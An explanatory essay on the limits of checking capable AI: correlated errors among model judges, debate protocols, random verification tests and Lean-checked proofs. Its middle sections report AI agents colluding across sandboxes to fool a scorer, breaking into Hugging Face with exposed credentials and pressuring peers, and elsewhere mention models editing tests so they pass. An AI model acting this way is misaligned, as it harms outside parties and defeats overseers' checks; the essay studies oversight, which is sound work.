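| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 | 2.6 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the value of extra opinions is lost with the first small amount of correlation. A hundred opinions are worth about 17 independent ones at a correlation of 0.05, and about two at 0.5.

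### Language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

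*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

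Neither of these measures is the *r* in the formula, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured *r* directly. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other, and their answers were compared with the majority view of 100 people. On the main test the average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

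Some questions are hard or ambiguous for everyone, which can lead judges to make the same mistakes. In Kohli's tests, this explained at most about a third of the shortfall. People also make correlated mistakes, but apparently fewer. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. These were ordinary people judging everyday sentences, and two surgeons from the same medical school might share more mistakes.

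Adding judges does not help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on similar tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test in which a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but nobody without the correct answers could have known which one to believe.

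Estimates of the correlation depend heavily on how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, so 0.77 probably exaggerates how similar the models' judgement is.

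All these studies compare different models or different versions of the same model. Exact copies would presumably share more errors, but not all of them, because language models choose their words partly at random and each copy may have different information.

### Changing together

Correlated motives matter as much as correlated errors. An expert who cares only about money will cheat once the gain exceeds the expected penalty, and experts with different motives will reach that point at different times.

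Suppose each of 1,000 human experts starts cheating when the chance of getting caught falls below a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly between 0% and 20%. When the chance falls from 20% to 19%, 50 of them start cheating and inspectors catch nine or ten. Overseers learn that something is wrong while 95% of the experts are still honest, so a client's second opinion will almost certainly come from an honest expert.

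If the experts are 1,000 copies of one AI, and each cheats only when its chance of being caught is below 10%, then they all start cheating when that chance drops from 11% to 9%. Overseers get no early cases to learn from, and second opinions become worthless as soon as first ones do. Inspectors would then catch about 90 copies, so the change would be hard to miss, but by then every client would depend on a dishonest expert and have no honest copy to consult.

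Real copies would probably not switch at exactly the same moment, since they work on different tasks under different instructions. How closely their switches would coincide is an empirical question, and the best evidence so far comes from an accident.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. The agents were supposed to work alone in separate sandboxes. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into in the intended way.

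METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, describes what followed. All the agents could download software from the same internal store, and some noticed traces of other agents there. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task used the store to leave a message asking for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July about 1,200 had joined, and they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

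The agents quickly worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flags, so hundreds of agents worked together on ways to fool it. Some hoped to learn how the scorer worked from material on Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day it found a way to make the company's server release unrelated data, and another agent ran its own code on the servers.

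About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, more than 90% quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. In their written reasoning, they mostly said they joined because the research into cheating would be useful and because they wanted to help their peers. The attack faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

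The break-in shows that putting agents in separate sandboxes does not make them independent. OpenAI had created no channel between the agents, but they found one, and when one agent discovered a trick, hundreds could soon use it. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype never intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, so using a second model from the same developer did not prevent cooperation either.

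It is harder to say how much of this came from the agents being copies. They were also talking to one another, had similar tasks and were trying to defeat the same scorer. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations. Different people in the same position might also have gone along with the others. Most of the tens of thousands of agents never used the board, so the 90% figure covers only those that had already joined a group devoted largely to cheating.

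Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is the most worrying detail for the theory of second opinions. "Recruiter" agents looked for those with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In the economic models, an expert exposes a rival's lie because doing so wins a client. An agent willing to accept a lower score to help the group might not expose the lie, and penalties aimed at individual agents would not deter it much.

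### What is easier with copies

Copies also have advantages for an overseer. To find out whether 1,000 human surgeons are competent, an overseer has to assess each one. If 1,000 AI surgeons are copies, the overseer can learn a great deal about all of them from a thorough test of one, and a correction can reach all of them at once. However, testing one copy alone does not show how a group will behave. Testing a single isolated agent would not have revealed that hundreds would organise an attack together.

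Models from rival developers can add some independence. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI judges that checked product labels, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. By the formula, this raises the ceiling from about 1.9 independent opinions to 2.9. The 21 judges together were worth only about 2.6 independent opinions, but they did better than any one judge. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, and in each of the three most similar pairs, the two judges came from different companies.

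Choosing judges for their differences seems to work better than choosing the most accurate ones or mixing brands. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. The new members were individually less accurate, but the panels became more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

Competition between AI experts is also easy to create, but among human experts it has had mixed results. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study of undercover visits to German garages, which found less fraud where more garages were close together. In Switzerland, however, the number of dentists nearby made no difference. In one laboratory experiment, price competition led to more undertreatment and overcharging than fixed prices did. Copies hired out by one company don't compete unless somebody gives them opposing goals, as researchers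 did in the debate experiments.

### Who can be the outside expert?

METR's investigation is an early example of outside experts who could not do their work without AI. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, to read most of this material. OpenAI provided the computing credits, which cost about $400,000.

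METR found that this assistant made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second AI agent review the case, and it suggested that the assistant might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. METR did not notice its assistants lying but could not rule it out.

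The human investigators could still catch such errors when they looked closely, and METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. The investigators were short of time, so more people could have helped. Extra people would not have helped if the agents had been doing work that no human could follow, just as no human witness could tell a court what a competent superhuman surgeon would have done.

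Outside experts also need access that the company cannot easily withhold. OpenAI set the date range for METR's investigation, and the two organisations agreed on the seven questions it would cover. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the report notes every important removal. METR could not run the model mainly responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the company's findings.

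When no human can match the expert, the obvious source of a second opinion is a rival developer's best model. It would have comparable ability, and its developer would have a commercial reason to want faults found. But the most capable models' mistakes also overlap the most. An older or weaker model might share fewer of the expert's mistakes, but it would make more of its own. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge cannot recognise the correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

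Developers might train a model to differ from the others. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation to 0.20 would make the nine-judge panel worth 3.5 independent votes instead of 2.2. Nobody has yet shown how to do this without making the judges worse.

It would also be hard to know whether such an effort had succeeded, because measuring how correlated the errors are requires knowing the right answers, and not just how often the models agree. Suppose two equally accurate models agree on 91% of a set of yes-or-no questions. They could each be right 95% of the time and make independent mistakes, in which case only about 0.2% of the answers they agree on are wrong. Or they could each be right 90% of the time with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, in which case 6% are wrong.

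People could measure how correlated the models' errors are on questions people can answer, and assume that the correlation stays the same on harder ones. But if errors keep becoming more alike as models improve, that assumption would make the second opinion look more independent than it is.

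## Which checks work without understanding the work?

For some tasks, a client can check the work without a second expert, using a test that even a brilliant cheat would fail. Multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) is one such task. Each entry in the product is calculated by multiplying a row of one matrix by a column of the other, number by number, and adding up the results. If both matrices have 10,000 rows and columns, the obvious method takes a trillion multiplications. A client who hired a supplier to do this could check the answer by repeating the whole calculation, but would then be doing all the work the supplier was hired to do.

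In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a test that needs much less computation. To check the supplier's answer *C* for the product of matrices *A* and *B*, the client writes down a random list *r* of 10,000 zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* multiplied by *r*. That takes about 300 million multiplications, and the client never has to work out the product of *A* and *B*.

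Here is a small example of an error the test catches. Suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the supplier writes 51 instead of 50.

| Random list | *A* times (*B* times the list) | *C* times the list | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
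| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

If a matrix of any size contains an error, at least half of all possible lists of 0s and 1s will expose it. Each wrong entry is multiplied by one number in the list. If that number changes from 0 to 1 and the rest of the list stays the same, the discrepancy in that row changes by the size of the error, so the discrepancy can't be zero both times. A correct answer always passes. Each repetition with a fresh list at least halves the chance of missing an error, so after 20 repetitions that chance is below one in a million. Spot checks of the 100 million entries would almost certainly miss a single wrong one.

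The supplier's ability doesn't change these odds, but the client must keep the lists unpredictable. A supplier who knew the client would use (1, 0) could write anything in the second column. A very capable AI system might therefore do better by attacking the client's random number generator, or the computer that makes the comparison, than by looking for a clever wrong answer. This is a realistic worry, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face had been looking for ways to fool their automatic scorer.

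### Questioning a stronger prover

Freivalds' test is a simple relative of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited abilities questions a prover with unlimited ones. For example, suppose a sommelier claims that two wines taste different, but the client cannot tell them apart. The client secretly tosses a coin to decide which wine to pour, then asks the sommelier to name it. A sommelier who is bluffing will be right about half the time, and has less than a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The client can therefore confirm an ability they lack. But the sommelier must not see the coin, and the test shows only that the sommelier can tell the glasses apart, which they might do by colour rather than taste.

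By 1990 computer scientists had worked out the limits of such questioning. A verifier with modest computing time can check the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with modest memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. ("Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.) These problems, known as PSPACE, include working out who would win many board games with perfect play. The verifier turns the question into algebra and tests the prover's formulas at random points, so the method works only for questions that somebody can state exactly.

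### Debate in theory

A human judgement cannot be turned into algebra, which is one reason for using two provers instead of one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing time can again settle any problem in PSPACE. For example, if one debater claims that White can force a win in a chess position and the other denies it, they can play the game out, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate.

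The judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a form of cross-examination in which one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a calculation and the other, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose and checks only that step. For a calculation of *m* steps, the judge reads about log₂(*m*) + 3 bits, each a single yes or no. That is 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion, so making the calculation a thousand times longer adds only ten bits to the judge's reading.

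This assumes that Bob can find the mistake. Suppose Alice offers a 1,000-step argument for a false conclusion, and every step looks plausible. Bob may know that the conclusion is false and still be unable to say which step is wrong. The judge cannot side with him just because he insists there is a mistake somewhere, since Bob could say the same of a sound argument. Beth Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it came up in experiments. It resembles the problem with the financial products whose flaws were much easier to hide than to find.

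*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by changing Bob's task. Bob estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice has to identify a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Bob wins. He doesn't need much more computing power than Alice. However, some sound arguments also lose, namely those whose conclusions would change if the estimates changed slightly. Experts can make mistakes even in proofs about how to check experts. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

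A later protocol, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), helps explain the objection to delicate arguments. In one of the paper's examples, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 are correct and support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 are, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has a 26% chance of finding a lie if he checks one of the 66 at random, and a more than 99% chance if he checks 16. If Alice had said that only 50 papers met the standard, a single lie could change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if she relies on an argument that fragile.

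Bob needs more debates when each claim rests on further claims. With a one in four chance of picking a false claim at each of five levels, a debate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing Alice, and Bob would need about 4,700 debates to be 99% sure of catching her. That is still far less work than checking every branch of an argument with 99 claims at each level, which would take nearly ten billion judgements. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for it.

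The theorems assume that the judge answers the last small question correctly and that the debaters really are opponents. Neither is certain in practice. In the experiments, weak judges often gained little from debate when they could already see all the evidence, and copies of one model might cooperate instead of competing.

### A counterexample anyone can check

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest real case of a check that still works despite a wide gap in ability. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the map can be undone, so no two inputs give the same output.

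In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others, and the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the third output by hand. It is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which for the second input is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Checking the other outputs and confirming that the determinant is −2 everywhere each take a few more lines.

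The mathematician Terence Tao called checking the counterexample "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. Finding the map was harder, because more than 1,300 coefficients all had to equal zero for the determinant to be constant. Tao thought a brute-force search was highly unlikely to have found such a map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program.

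Mathematicians knew that the conjecture was false before they knew why, and their explanations are still incomplete. In his post, Tao derives the map from the multiplication of simple polynomials, but says he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one key step. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which terms appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

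### What a proof checker checks

Most theorems can't be settled by a single example, so somebody has to check a long argument. Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to state: no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, but about two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it.

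Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write out a proof in full. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The proof that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, uses Lean's definition of 2 as the number after the number after 0. One of Lean's rules is that adding "the number after *b*" to *a* gives the number after *a* + *b*. Applying this twice turns 2 + 2 into the number after the number after 2, which is 4. Proofs of deep theorems consist of an enormous number of equally mechanical steps, and the kernel checks each one the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it.

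In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with occasional instructions from one researcher. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at a line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 15 months, but nobody has to read it all because Lean checks the steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no "sorry", the word that marks a step as unproved.

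People still have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses, because the kernel cannot check whether these express what was meant. If the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem left out the word "positive", it would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A formula may also mean something different in Lean than it does on paper. For example, subtraction of ordinary counting numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 is 0. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one mathematicians had already written and read for Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics.

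Reading the statement takes more care when the definitions are less familiar. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a proof, written by one of its models, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. With the best possible method, the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices therefore grows like *n*^2.25. The paper is 111 pages long, but Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the Lean statement as short and readable. It defines which operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, and defines the exponent by how slowly the total can grow.

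Maier also found a difference that only a reader would notice. The paper's theorem allows division, but the Lean version doesn't. This hardly matters for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division does not change it over infinite number systems. But the paper also proves that multiplying matrices of any given size takes at least a certain number of multiplications or divisions, and the Lean proof does not cover that. In October OpenAI had withdrawn three other manuscripts, none of them checked in Lean, after somebody found a sign error.

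The theorem also implies that, for large matrices, checking a product with Freivalds' test is easier than computing it. The effort of checking grows like *n*², and the theorem rules out computing the product with about the same effort, which many researchers had expected to become possible eventually.

The kernel is a program and could have a bug. Programmers have found bugs in proof checkers before, and a system trying to pass off a false theorem would have reason to look for one. Running the proof through several independently written kernels, on machines the system cannot reach, would make a false theorem much harder to pass off. A kernel is also short enough for people to study closely, unlike the model that wrote the proof.

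### Two years of review and 60 hours of work

Expert review protects people less well when the attacker is more able than the reviewers. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way to prove who sent a message. An international team designed it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate to become an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, then found a serious weakness in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

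The model found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier research had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one. For the smallest version of the scheme, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

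The reviewers had not necessarily done a bad job. A review like this shows that a certain group of people looked for a flaw and did not find one, which is good evidence about attackers of similar ability but poor evidence about better ones. Nobody could have given the reviewers a short proof that HAWK was safe. A successful attack is much easier to check, since anyone can choose a secret key at random and see whether the attack recovers it.

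In the same project, the model also improved the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. People could test the project's other attack by running it, but this one would need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so they had to understand it to check it. The model took a week to devise the attack, and two of Anthropic's researchers, again not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

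### Correct answers to the wrong question

Even a check that nobody can fool covers only the problem as someone wrote it down. Suppose a bakery has 100 oven places and 150 kg of flour a day. Each cake or loaf takes one oven place. A cake uses 2 kg of flour and earns £3, and a loaf uses 1 kg and earns £2. An AI system recommends 50 cakes and 50 loaves as the most profitable plan, earning £250. The baker can check this without knowing how the system found the plan. Adding the oven limit (cakes + loaves ≤ 100) to the flour limit (2 × cakes + loaves ≤ 150) gives 3 × cakes + 2 × loaves ≤ 250. The left-hand side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than £250.

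The same kind of certificate exists for planning problems with millions of variables, such as running a power grid. But it proves only that a plan is the best answer to the problem as stated. If the baker forgot to mention that only 30 customers a day want cake, the certificate is still valid, even though the bakery throws away 20 cakes every evening.

A more capable system makes this problem worse, because it can find more ways to meet the stated requirement without doing what people wanted. If a programmer asks only for a list in alphabetical order, an empty list will pass. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in badly set up training have edited a program's tests to make them always pass, instead of fixing the program. They also describe an AI carrying out a social science project. If it compared hundreds of groups of people and reported only the most surprising difference, its paper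 could be worthless even if all its calculations were correct. The instructions might not forbid this, because human researchers are expected to know not to do it.

Mathematicians disagree about whether a correct proof is enough. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but write that solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be a good target because solving it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can understand them.

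Some of their colleagues see it differently. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that there is a crisis but argues that mathematicians have always ranged from those who mainly want to solve problems to those who mainly want to understand. In one of the *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that some human proofs already contain more than any one mathematician can absorb.

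The 9/4 paper provides some evidence for the medallists' fear. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, the paper also contained the solution to another problem, open since the 1970s, about how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI released the proof without noticing this, and the understanding came only after publication, when two outside mathematicians spotted the solution. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumes that an AI proof extending Yuen's own research is correct because of the Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it.

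Losing understanding matters to an overseer even when every theorem is true, because someone has to decide which statements are worth proving and whether a definition captures what people care about. Mathematicians have learned to make those judgments largely by working through proofs.

### How much work could take a checkable form?

Software is the most promising candidate outside mathematics. In 2009 Australian researchers finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, and the work took roughly 20 person-years, including the tools. Hardly anyone could put that much work into proving software correct. But people had also expected a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years, and if AI reduces the work of proving programs correct as sharply, developers could routinely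 demand such proofs for encryption, access controls and medical devices.

Such proofs depend on assumptions about the world outside the program. The seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked as specified, and it did not cover the timing of operations. In 2018 researchers revealed that many processors could leak secrets through differences in timing.

In engineering, a program can confirm that a bridge design meets a building code but not that the code suits the soil. In medicine, a program can check a prescription against known drug interactions, but no proof can establish that a new drug works. That requires a trial, which takes time. Legal advice, business strategy and public policy have checkable parts, such as the arithmetic in a budget, but the main question in each is usually what to aim for or what other people will do, and neither has an agreed formal statement. Nobody seems to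 have measured how much consequential work can be checked by a program or a proof. A reasonable guess is that much of programming and calculation could take a checkable form, but only a small part of advice could.

Li and colleagues name training on automatically checked answers as one of the main drivers of recent progress in AI, so AI may pull furthest ahead of people in the fields where people can best check it. That is some comfort if the skills a model learns in those fields do not carry over to fields without such checks, but many of them probably do.

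People can also require that work come in a form they can check. For example, a dam operator could accept control software only if it came with a proof that the gates never release more than a fixed amount of water per hour. The operator would not need to understand the software, but engineers would still have to choose the limit, and to do that they would need to know what lies downstream.
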